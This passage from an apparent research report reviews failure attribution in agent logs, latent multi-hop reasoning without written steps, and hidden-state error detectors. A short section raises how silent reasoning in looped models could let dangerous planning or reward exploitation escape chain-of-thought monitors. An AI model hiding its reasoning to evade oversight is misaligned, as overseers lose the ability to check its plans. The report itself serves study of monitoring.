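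The average moved later mainly because so many early errors disappeared. Among solutions that were still right after the calculator step, the share that then failed fell slightly, from 6.5% before training to 5.4% at the end, so the final steps did not become riskier. The "none" row exactly equals the share of right answers, so the table doesn't count wrong steps in solutions that ended correctly.

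### Which error is decisive?

Long agent runs often contain several mistakes, and many of them do no harm. Suppose an agent has to buy an adult train ticket for Friday. At step 2 it searches for Thursday, notices the mistake, and searches again. At step 5 it mistakes the child fare for the adult fare, and at step 6 it buys a child's ticket. The first error is at step 2, but the run would still have failed without it.

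In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore look for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success. In the example, it is step 5.

Which error counts as decisive depends on what may change after the correction. In the formal definition, the actions before the corrected step stay the same, and the later ones are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read strictly, this means that all later actions become correct, so correcting step 2 also leads to the right ticket, and the decisive error is simply the first error. Step 5 is decisive only if later actions change no more than the correction requires. The annotators had to judge this case by case, looking for the mistakes serious enough to cause the failure.

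Other definitions take recovery into account directly. *Aegis* (2025) looks for the first subtask that fails and leaves out slips that the agent corrects itself. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) looks for the action that puts the system into a state from which later actions fail unless they work around it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, the paper blames the fact-checking agent, because the run could still have been saved until then. Under the rule of Zhang, Yin and colleagues, the invented fact would normally be the decisive error. A score on one benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to another, even if both are presented as measuring who caused the failure.

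### Finding the decisive step

Who&When, a dataset by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents on questions that require web searches and other tools. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the runs, or almost half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgments and settled those cases by discussion.

Some of the logs come from teams assembled by a program and have at most 10 steps. The others come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. The table shows the share of decisive steps that each model located exactly. In the GPT-4o rows, the model was told the right answer to the task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the results for newer models.

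| Checker | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading one step at a time | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |

When GPT-4o read short logs whole, it did worse than chance at finding the step with the error. It was much better at naming the responsible agent, with 54% accuracy on short logs, because it could use the entire conversation and had fewer options to choose from. On the longest logs, its accuracy at finding the step was close to zero with every method.

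The 2026 models are far better, but they still miss about half the decisive steps in short logs and most of those in long ones. Their exact ranking means little because the percentages are based on about 63 short logs and 28 long ones. For example, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 on long logs by a single run.

Part of the difficulty is that Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote but not everything it was shown. According to Chen and colleagues, this makes it impossible to assign the failure reliably in at least 21% of cases. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with full records of each agent's instructions and inputs. Removing the inputs and other background information lowered a checker's accuracy at finding the faulty step from 30% to 17%. Letting the checker test its guess by re-running the system from the suspected step raised accuracy to 33%.

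In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, decisive errors were concentrated in the early steps, where the lead agent plans the work. Early errors were also the hardest to find. Checkers located 8% of the decisive errors in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, when a search returns no results, while a bad late step tends to leave an obvious contradiction nearby.

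AgentErrorBench contains annotated failed runs from household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and general research questions (GAIA). In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPRM, their process reward model that reads ahead, could find the earliest error in these runs. They had trained it only on mathematics.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | GAIA | Average |
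|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 28% | 30% | 26% | 28% |
| AgentDebug, a debugging method using GPT-4.1 | 35% | 42% | 58% | 45% |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 46% | 51% | 67% | 54% |

Encouragingly, a checker trained on mathematics did better here than a method designed for agents. When the checker also had to identify the part of the agent at fault, such as memory or planning, its average fell to 39%.

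Sinha and colleagues read the annotations in this benchmark to see whether self-conditioning occurs outside their running-sum task. They estimate that 48% of the ALFWorld failures, 33% of the WebShop failures and 20% of the GAIA failures resemble self-conditioning. In one of these failures, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the running sum. An agent may repeat a mistake simply because it fails to find a better action, and nobody rewrote these histories to see whether the agent would then have done better.

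Automatic attribution still misses about half the decisive steps, so it is more useful for deciding where to look than for deciding what went wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends using it to rank suspicious steps and group similar incidents, and having a person approve the verdict. It recommends a verdict of "unresolved" when the evidence fits several causes.

### Actions that a right result cannot undo

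In the bakery problem, a model that mistakenly writes 158 but still reaches the correct answer, 21, has done no lasting harm. But an agent's wrong step may have deleted a file, paid the wrong person or sent a private document to a stranger, and a correct final report doesn't reverse any of that.

One remedy is to check the final state of the world as well as the answer. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) does this for agents that control a robot arm at a laboratory bench. A run can produce an accurate measurement and still fail because the robot knocked over a part or put it back in the wrong place. But such a check covers only effects that its designers thought of and that are still visible at the end, so inspecting the bench would not reveal, for example, an email the agent had sent.

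Failure attribution also misses harmful steps in runs that succeed. It is used on failed runs to find the decisive error, the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. If an agent leaks a customer's data and then completes its task, the leak doesn't count as a decisive error because there was no failure to reverse. Reviewers have to read successful runs too to find such steps.

The timing of the check matters even more. To prevent harm, a check has to run before the action, using only the request, the history and the proposed action. GPRM uses later steps to judge an earlier one, and the re-runs in TraceElephant need an environment that can return to its earlier state, so neither can be used to decide whether a real payment should go ahead.

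False alarms then become a bigger problem, because each one stops the work. If a checker wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt 45% of 30-action runs at least once. If it checks only three actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions, that falls to about 6%. The checker still can't judge those actions in isolation. In the ticket example, the purchase at step 6 is a sensible response to the fare the agent believed it had found. To stop the purchase, the checker has to go back to the page that the agent misread at step 5.

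## Two-hop questions answered without written steps

Some reasoning leaves no written record. Suppose someone asks a model which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, and tells it to reply with one word. To answer, the model has to combine two facts, that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, but it writes only "radon".

"Which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death?" is a two-hop question. The model must find his age, 86, which is called the bridge entity, and then the element with that number, radon. If the model answers "francium", which is element 87, it may have taken Tesla's age to be 87, or it may have found 86 and then picked the wrong element. Because the model wrote no steps, an expert has no trace in which to mark the first error.

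Asking the two questions separately narrows down the cause of a wrong answer. A model that gives 86 for Tesla's age and radon for element 86, but still answers "francium" to the combined question, can recall both facts but has failed to combine them. Researchers have to look at the hidden states to find out where that failure happened.

### The logit lens

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer can use a process called attention to add information from earlier tokens to a token's hidden state, and can also add facts stored in the model's parameters. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

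The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post, applies the same conversion to an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state at the chosen layer, norm rescales it, W is the matrix the model uses for its real output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "86" were probable at layer 12 and "radon" only from layer 25, the model would seem to have computed Tesla's age before the element.

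The method decodes single tokens, so it usually shows only the beginning of a name like Stevie Wonder. It may also miss information that early layers hold in a form the final conversion can't decode. As with a probe, finding the bridge entity doesn't prove that the model uses it.

### Strong first hops, weak second hops

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". In this example, the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother, Lula.

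The first-hop test measured how probable "Stevie" was in the hidden state at the end of the song title, before and after replacing the song with "Thriller" or replacing "the singer of" with "a plagiarist of". If the model works out who the singer is, "Stevie" should be more probable with the original wording in more than half of cases, the rate expected by chance.

To test the second hop, the researchers nudged the hidden state in the direction that made "Stevie" more probable and checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for the direct prompt, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows the share of prompts with the expected result at the best layer for each model.

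| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song replaced | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, relation replaced | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Larger models performed the first hop more reliably, but not the second. Results also varied a lot across the 52 kinds of question, with strong evidence for both hops together in at most about a fifth of them.

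These percentages count only the direction of a change, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. The second test also ignores whether the answer is right. If a model has the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother, moving towards that name still counts as a success. This makes sense for a study of whether the model connects the two facts, but the figures of 61% to 65% don't measure accuracy.

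### Too late to look it up?

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed that the second hop is weak because the first can finish too late in the model's layers. A model runs through its layers once per token, from bottom to top. If a model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" works out "John Lennon" only at layer 20, and the layers that store the name of Lennon's wife are below that, it can't go back and use them to retrieve her name.

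One study tested six Llama and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers discarded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then compared questions that each model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong even though it knew both facts.

To read the hidden states, the researchers used Patchscopes, which moves a state into a different prompt. The new prompt gives one-line descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with "x". They replaced the state for "x" with the one from "Imagine" and let the model continue. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, the state contained the bridge entity. This often worked at early layers where the logit lens would have missed the name.

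The bridge entity typically appeared in the early layers, at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine". The answer appeared in later layers, at the last token of the question. This order suggests that the model performs the two hops one after the other.

The researchers then tried to correct the failed answers by giving the model more layers of processing. In this method, called back-patching, they took a hidden state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same token, and reran the model from there. The last two columns show how many failures this corrected.

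| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first found, right answers | Bridge entity first found, wrong answers | Repaired at end of description | Repaired at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
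| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The timing only weakly supports the explanation that models fail because they identify the bridge entity too late. Llama 3 8B identified it three layers later when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly, and two other models did so one or two layers later. In the remaining three, the difference was half a layer or less, and two of those identified it slightly earlier when they answered incorrectly.

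Back-patching is better evidence because it changes the answer. But Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs. The figures show that running some layers again could often help, but not that resolving the first hop too late caused each of those failures.

A rival explanation is that the error occurs at the end of the question. The model may identify the bridge entity in time but then extract a wrong answer because several possible answers compete. In all four Llama models, back-patching repaired slightly more failures at the last token than at the end of the description, which is compatible with either explanation.

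### Invented facts

Right answers are also hard to interpret, because a model may have memorized them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because it has often seen the actress and the country mentioned together. The researchers therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

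Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, went further and used invented facts. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on statements about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They phrased each fact in 30 ways so that the models would learn the fact rather than a particular wording. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models to answer such questions. The test used the other 243 couples.

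All four models learned the separate facts. They did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step, but performed at chance when they had to answer immediately.

The researchers then tested the "too late" explanation. They noted that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts for a question would be in a workable order about half the time, so bad ordering alone should leave accuracy near 50%, not at chance. They also forced Llama 3 8B to learn the facts in the right layer order by training only layers 0 to 12 on who was married to whom and only layers 12 to 24 on birthplaces, but the model still failed. Training the model to form the bridge entity in its hidden state also failed, because what it learned about the training questions did not carry over to new ones.

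Llama 3 8B did score above zero when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also succeeded when one of the facts was real. For example, after learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name the language's creator, Martin Odersky, although nothing in its training connected her with him.

Accuracy in this mixed setting was about 20%. The model knew almost all the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones, so it combined the facts in roughly three of every ten cases where it knew both. Memorization can't explain even this modest rate. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why having one real fact helped.

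### A small transformer trained from scratch

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible answer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer only on artificial facts, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The data contained 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and every fact linked one entity to another through one of 200 relations. The model learned all 40,000 facts.

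For 95% of the facts, the training data also included two-hop questions that used them. These can be called rehearsed facts. The model saw the other 5%, the isolated facts, only on their own.

In the Lennon example, "Lennon's wife is Yoko Ono" is rehearsed if the model has been trained on the fact that the wife of the performer of "Jealous Guy", another Lennon song, is Yoko Ono. It is isolated if the model has learned it only as a direct statement about Lennon.

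Combining the two kinds gives four tests. All of them use questions that the model never saw in training.

| Test | Fact for first hop | Fact for second hop | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | rehearsed | rehearsed | 100% | 100% |
| Test-OI | isolated | rehearsed | over 80% | 97% |
| Test-IO | rehearsed | isolated | almost 0% | 97% |
| Test-OO | isolated | isolated | almost 0% | 84% |

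The standard model's failures depend entirely on the second hop. It could start from an isolated fact but not finish with one, even though it answered the same fact correctly when asked directly. (The looped model is the proposed fix, described below.)

Each question has three tokens, one for the starting entity and one for each of the two relations. Using the logit lens, the researchers saw the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first hop, emerge at the first relation's token by layer 5. From layer 6, the final answer became more probable at the second relation's token. They therefore treated the layer-5 state at the first relation's token as the model's representation of the bridge entity.

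They next replaced that state with one for the same entity from a different fact. In the Lennon example, they would take the state that "the performer of Jealous Guy" produces and put it into the question about "Imagine". If the model still answers correctly, it represents Lennon in the same way in both contexts. Early in training, the model usually answered incorrectly after the swap. Swaps from rehearsed facts began to work at about the time that accuracy on Test-II rose, and swaps from isolated facts began to work later, when accuracy on Test-OI rose. Putting random noise in the same place made the model answer incorrectly, so it was using that state.

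This explains why the first hop generalizes. Once the model represents Lennon in one way, it no longer matters which song led to him.

When the model answers a direct question about Lennon's wife, the lower layers find Yoko Ono by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn that state into the output token. In a two-hop question, the lower layers have identified only Lennon by that point, so the upper layers have to combine "Lennon" with "wife" themselves. Direct questions never trained them to do this. They can do it for rehearsed facts because two-hop training questions required it.

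Two results support this account. For direct questions, a linear formula predicted the final hidden state almost perfectly from the one at layer 5, so little computation was left after that layer. The fit was much worse for two-hop questions. Blocking attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8 barely affected direct questions, but blocking attention from the second relation to the bridge entity in those layers reduced two-hop accuracy to almost zero.

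In the most convincing test, Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as hidden states instead of tokens. They used no new two-hop questions, yet the model improved substantially on both tests it had failed. The model had already learned the facts, but not in the upper layers, where it needed them for the second hop.

### The looped fix

The more elegant fix is to give the upper four layers the same parameters as the lower four, so that the model runs one block twice. Whatever the block learns about looking up Lennon's wife is then available on the second run. This works only if the bridge entity's state resembles an ordinary input. The researchers compared the bridge entity's state at layer 5 with the state at layer 1 when the same entity was given as a token. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was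 0.81 in the looped model and almost exactly 0 in the standard one.

The size of the gain is a little uncertain because an appendix reports lower scores for the looped model, about 80% on Test-OI and 60% on Test-OO, than the 97% and 84% in the main results. The number of layers may explain the difference, since deeper looped models did better and a four-layer one reached only about 10% on Test-OO. On real facts from Wikidata, two looped models scored 62% and 66% on Test-OO.

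How much of this applies to a large language model is less clear. The toy model was trained on about seven two-hop questions for every rehearsed fact. Earlier work found that models of this kind learn to combine facts only when that ratio is above about 5.4, and in one collection of real questions it was about 0.5. Even the Wikidata test used an unusually dense group of facts. Ordinary text also doesn't divide facts clearly into rehearsed and isolated ones, because it mentions well-known people in many contexts.

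Still, the toy model would explain the puzzle in the fine-tuning results. Two invented facts correspond to Test-OO, where the standard model fails. In the mixed setting, the invented fact always came first and the real one second. If the model had rehearsed the real fact during pretraining, this would correspond to Test-OI, where the standard model succeeds. The toy model also predicts that a model should fail when the real fact comes first and the invented one second. Balesni and colleagues did not report that combination, but it would be easy to test.

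### How far newer models have come

Larger and newer models do much better on natural facts. The figures below are from January 2026 and are for questions like the one about Tesla. The questions were designed so that always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

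For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the prompt also contained filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. The filler is the same for every question and carries no information, but it gives the model more tokens at which to compute before answering. Gemini's results are somewhat uncertain because its reasoning can't be switched off. The tests counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model used hidden reasoning.

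Claude Opus 4.5, tested on the same set, got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing, so lack of knowledge wasn't the obstacle.

The compounding formula from the start of the report fits Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions but not the scores on four-hop questions. If Gemini makes one connection between facts 60% of the time, it should make two in a row 36% of the time, and it scored 34%. It should make the three connections in a four-hop question about 22% of the time, but every model, including Gemini, scored at or near chance on those questions. A constant error rate would not produce that drop, but the drop might occur if the models run out of layers.

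*ImplicitHop* (October 2026) found a similar decline. Its main tests used DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. From memory, the models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt contained the facts, with invented names and 16 decoy chains, they scored at least 94% on questions with up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi scored 29% and the other two scored at chance.

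So most of the difficulty at two and three hops comes from recalling facts from memory in sequence, rather than from combining them. But the format matters even when all the facts are in the prompt. On artificial graphs, the same models almost always named a direct neighbor of a given node but named a node two links away only 9% to 40% of the time.

Smaller models fail at simpler tasks. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then gave them prompts with the birth years of three people. Each of three other people was described as born in the same year as one of the first three, and the models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. None of the several architectures tested reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Answering such questions without written steps evidently takes more scale or training.

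The limit may have risen again with the newest models. Informal tests suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle four or five hops without written steps, even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests were small and unsystematic, so they give only a rough idea of the trend.

### When the model writes the hops down

A model that writes down the bridge entity doesn't need a second lookup in the upper layers. Once "86" is in the text, the model processes it from the bottom layer like any other token and only has to answer a direct question about element 86. In the artificial setting that Zhang and colleagues used, another group had trained a model to write the bridge entity and reached nearly 100% on Test-OO, better than the loop.

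Written hops also allow researchers to separate missing knowledge from failed combination. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, built 967 four-hop questions for this purpose, with expert-reviewed answers to every step. One of them runs as follows:

1. Who wrote *Candida*? Bernard Shaw.
2. What was Shaw's country of citizenship? Ireland.
3. How many different committees of three can be formed from seven people? 35.
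4. Which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968? Fine Gael.

The model sees only the combined question and four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0% | 72.1% |

Writing out the steps helps a model combine facts it knows, but doesn't supply facts it lacks. When models could answer all four single questions, they got only about 60% of the combined questions right without written steps, and writing them out added 21.9 percentage points. When they got three of the four single questions wrong, writing out the steps made no difference (−0.7 points).

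Gu and colleagues also measured how errors spread. They asked the model each step in turn, once with the correct answers to the earlier steps and once with its own answers. The error rate at step 4 was 28.3% with the correct answers and 33.0% with the model's own.

That increase of 4.7 points is surprisingly small. If mistakes were independent, about a third of the chains from the three models with published results for each step would contain a mistake in the first three steps. If every such mistake had carried through to the end, about half of the final answers would have been wrong.

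The answer options probably keep many of the mistakes from causing wrong answers. In the *Candida* question, all four options are Irish parties, so a model that misidentified Shaw as English could still infer from them that the question was about Ireland. In an open question, the same mistake might lead to a wrong answer more often.

Gu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, answering without written reasoning, got 86%, 87% and 85% on steps 1 to 3 but 66% on step 4, although it had the correct earlier answers. They conclude that later hops are inherently more fragile, but their data mostly show that the last one is hard. In the example, step 4 requires a subtraction and the founding date of a party, while step 1 only asks who wrote a well-known play. The effects of position and difficulty can't be separated here, as with the counts of early errors in ordinary traces.

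### Fewer written steps

Developers have reason to want models to write less, since every token takes time and money. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a released model, usable for programming, that runs its middle layers three times for every token to reach answers in fewer tokens. This is the same basic idea as the looped fix. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) discusses rumors that Astra also has a looped design.

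If such models can take more hops without writing them down, overseers will have fewer steps to check, and a monitor could not easily catch dangerous planning that never appears in the text. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 50% of the time without writing any reasoning.

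Trivia questions are an imperfect guide to that risk. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model exploiting a flawed reward or fooling an evaluation would often have the relevant facts in its context, or have learned them very well, and would not need to recall two obscure ones. The *ImplicitHop* results suggest that having the facts in context makes silent reasoning easier, since the same models that often failed at two hops from memory completed three almost perfectly from the prompt. An agent might likewise connect three entries in its own log without writing down the inference, so a reviewer would see only the entries and the action that followed.

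## Detecting errors from a model's internal activations

When a model combines facts without writing out its steps, its hidden states are the only place to look for a mistake. Hidden states may also reveal mistakes in written steps. Several groups have tried to build error detectors from them, using open models, most of which have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Checking a step by its computation

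Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, describe a method that Meta researchers developed for Llama 3.1 8B. Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) works in four stages:

1. **Replace parts of the model.** Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a block that transforms the hidden state of one token at a time. The researchers train a substitute for each MLP, called a transcoder, to produce nearly the same output from the same input. A transcoder builds its output from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to something recognizable, such as multiplication.
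2. **Build an attribution graph for each step.** This graph is a map of what influenced the model's output. Its nodes are input tokens, active features and possible output tokens, and its weighted arrows show how strongly one node affected another. The method starts from the output and follows the strongest influences backward.
3. **Summarize the graph.** After discarding weak influences, the method records how many features were active, how strongly and in which layers, how densely the nodes are connected, and how confident the model was in its next token.
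4. **Train a classifier.** It learns from labeled steps which of these measurements go with wrong steps.

For the faulty bakery step, 14 × 12 = 158, the graph would show which features led the model to "158". The classifier would judge only whether this graph resembles the graphs of earlier wrong steps, without redoing the multiplication.

The researchers tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K problems. For the expressions, they kept a label only if a program and a larger language model agreed on it. For GSM8K, the larger model labeled the steps and people reviewed a substantial share. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong steps.

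| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best measure based on output probabilities | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Best measure of how hidden states change across layers | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

CRV outperforms its competitors on all three, but none of them reads the step and checks it, as a critic or a process reward model does. The results therefore show that the graph contains information about errors, but they don't establish whether analyzing it works better than reading the text. When set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, CRV also flags 37% of the right ones in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues think it requires too much computation for routine checking and present it as a scientific instrument.

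The shape of the graph seems to contribute least to the signal, although the paper calls that signal a "structural fingerprint" of error. Removing the measurements of how the nodes connect lowered the arithmetic score only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing those of how active and influential the features were lowered it to 0.88.

The classifier also transfers poorly. After training on arithmetic expressions, it scored 0.57 on GSM8K, and after training on Boolean expressions it scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing. It beat the best baseline in only one of the six combinations of training task and new task. The researchers conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning leave different patterns. A developer would therefore need labeled errors from every kind of task the classifier has to cover.

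Unlike a simple score, the graph can indicate what to change. In one example, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105 instead of 147. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the researchers traced it to a very active feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough.

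These corrections show that a single feature can cause a particular wrong step. Two hand-picked cases don't show how often this happens, and the researchers already knew the multiplication was premature. Leaving the feature off permanently would presumably cause other errors, since the next step required multiplication.

### A probe that scored 0.95

Yuan and colleagues used a much simpler detector. They took the hidden state h at the last token of a finished trace and trained a linear probe to estimate the chance that the answer was wrong:

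p(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ turns the result into a probability. After training on 100 competition mathematics problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.95 on 200 others. Agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.82, and the model's stated confidence scored 0.67. That confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 when the model was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

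For the other four models with results on held-out problems, the probe scored between 0.72 and 0.85. Some of the signal may also have little to do with reasoning. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, solved only 33% of the training problems, while the 3B model solved 53%. This suggests that many failures came from the limit on trace length or the required answer format. A probe that reads the last token could then score well partly by distinguishing finished traces from unfinished ones.

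The probe also reportedly predicted failure from the first step, scoring 0.79, while a classifier trained on the text of that step scored 0.59. Comparing the 0.79 with the 0.95 from the larger test would be misleading, because the 0.79 comes from a sample of 89 traces on which the probe scored only 0.80 with the whole trace. The uncertainty is also large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84.

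Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects errors that it conceals in its text. But the text classifier works from word frequencies, so it can't check a calculation. In the paper's example of a hidden error, the model has to find how much milk 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 liters a day. It writes 52 × 5 = 260 and then 260 × 30 = 7,800, multiplying by 30 days instead of 7. The probe gave this trace a 93% chance of being wrong, but any careful reader would also catch the mistake from the text.

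Hidden-state probes have a smaller advantage when compared with a better text classifier. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that uses eleven features of the text, such as how often self-checking or backtracking appears in the trace. For two Qwen3 reasoning models, this classifier scored 0.77 to 0.78, while a hidden-state probe scored 0.81.

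### An error or a hard problem?

If the hidden state at the first step reflects how hard the problem is, a probe can use it to predict a wrong answer before the model has made any mistake. The near-equal scores for the first step and the whole trace fit this explanation, since the problem's difficulty is already set at the first step.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found a signal even earlier, with a probe that scored 0.84 after only four tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Half of the 1,500 problems came from the two easiest levels of the MATH dataset and half from the two hardest. The model solved 85% of the easy half and 32% of the hard half. At those rates, a detector given only which half a problem came from would score about 0.77.

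The probe scored 0.77 within the easy half of the problems and 0.72 within the hard half, so it detected more than which half a problem belonged to. The study used only one solution per problem, so the probe may still have detected finer differences in difficulty. Trace length may also explain the scores. The 512-token limit cut off 566 traces, and only about 620 answers were wrong in total, so many of the wrong answers may have come from traces that were cut off.

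The probe became less accurate later in the trace. David attributes this to easy problems finishing early, which leaves harder ones later in the trace. The same kind of selection can make a hazard appear to fall.

Comparing right and wrong traces for the same problem can separate errors from difficulty. Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and used the problems that had both kinds. The last column below gives AUROCs estimated from their effect sizes, assuming that the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

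| Model | Problems with both outcomes | Average error score, right traces | Average error score, wrong traces | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

For three of the four models, the probe seems to detect something about the particular trace. But for Qwen2.5-3B this signal is far weaker than 0.95 suggests, so much of that score probably reflects differences between problems. For the fourth, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction, although only 14 problems had both outcomes. The control used scores for whole traces, so it doesn't show that the first step contains any signal beyond difficulty.

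### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to turn the probe's signal into better answers:

| Attempt | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, best setting | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Probe's choice among 12 traces, compared with a random choice | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Asking the model to review and correct every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
| Patching with an equal blend of states | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

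Steering subtracted the probe's "error direction" from the hidden states while the model generated text. The gains were small, and the strongest setting lowered the 3B model's accuracy to 47%.

The second attempt only chose among finished traces, so its failure can't show whether the signal causes errors. The failure is consistent with the within-problem control, because all 12 traces attempt the same problem and a probe that mainly detects difficulty can do little to tell them apart. A majority vote reached 75% accuracy for both models, and at least one of the 12 traces was right on 88% of the problems for one model and 91% for the other.

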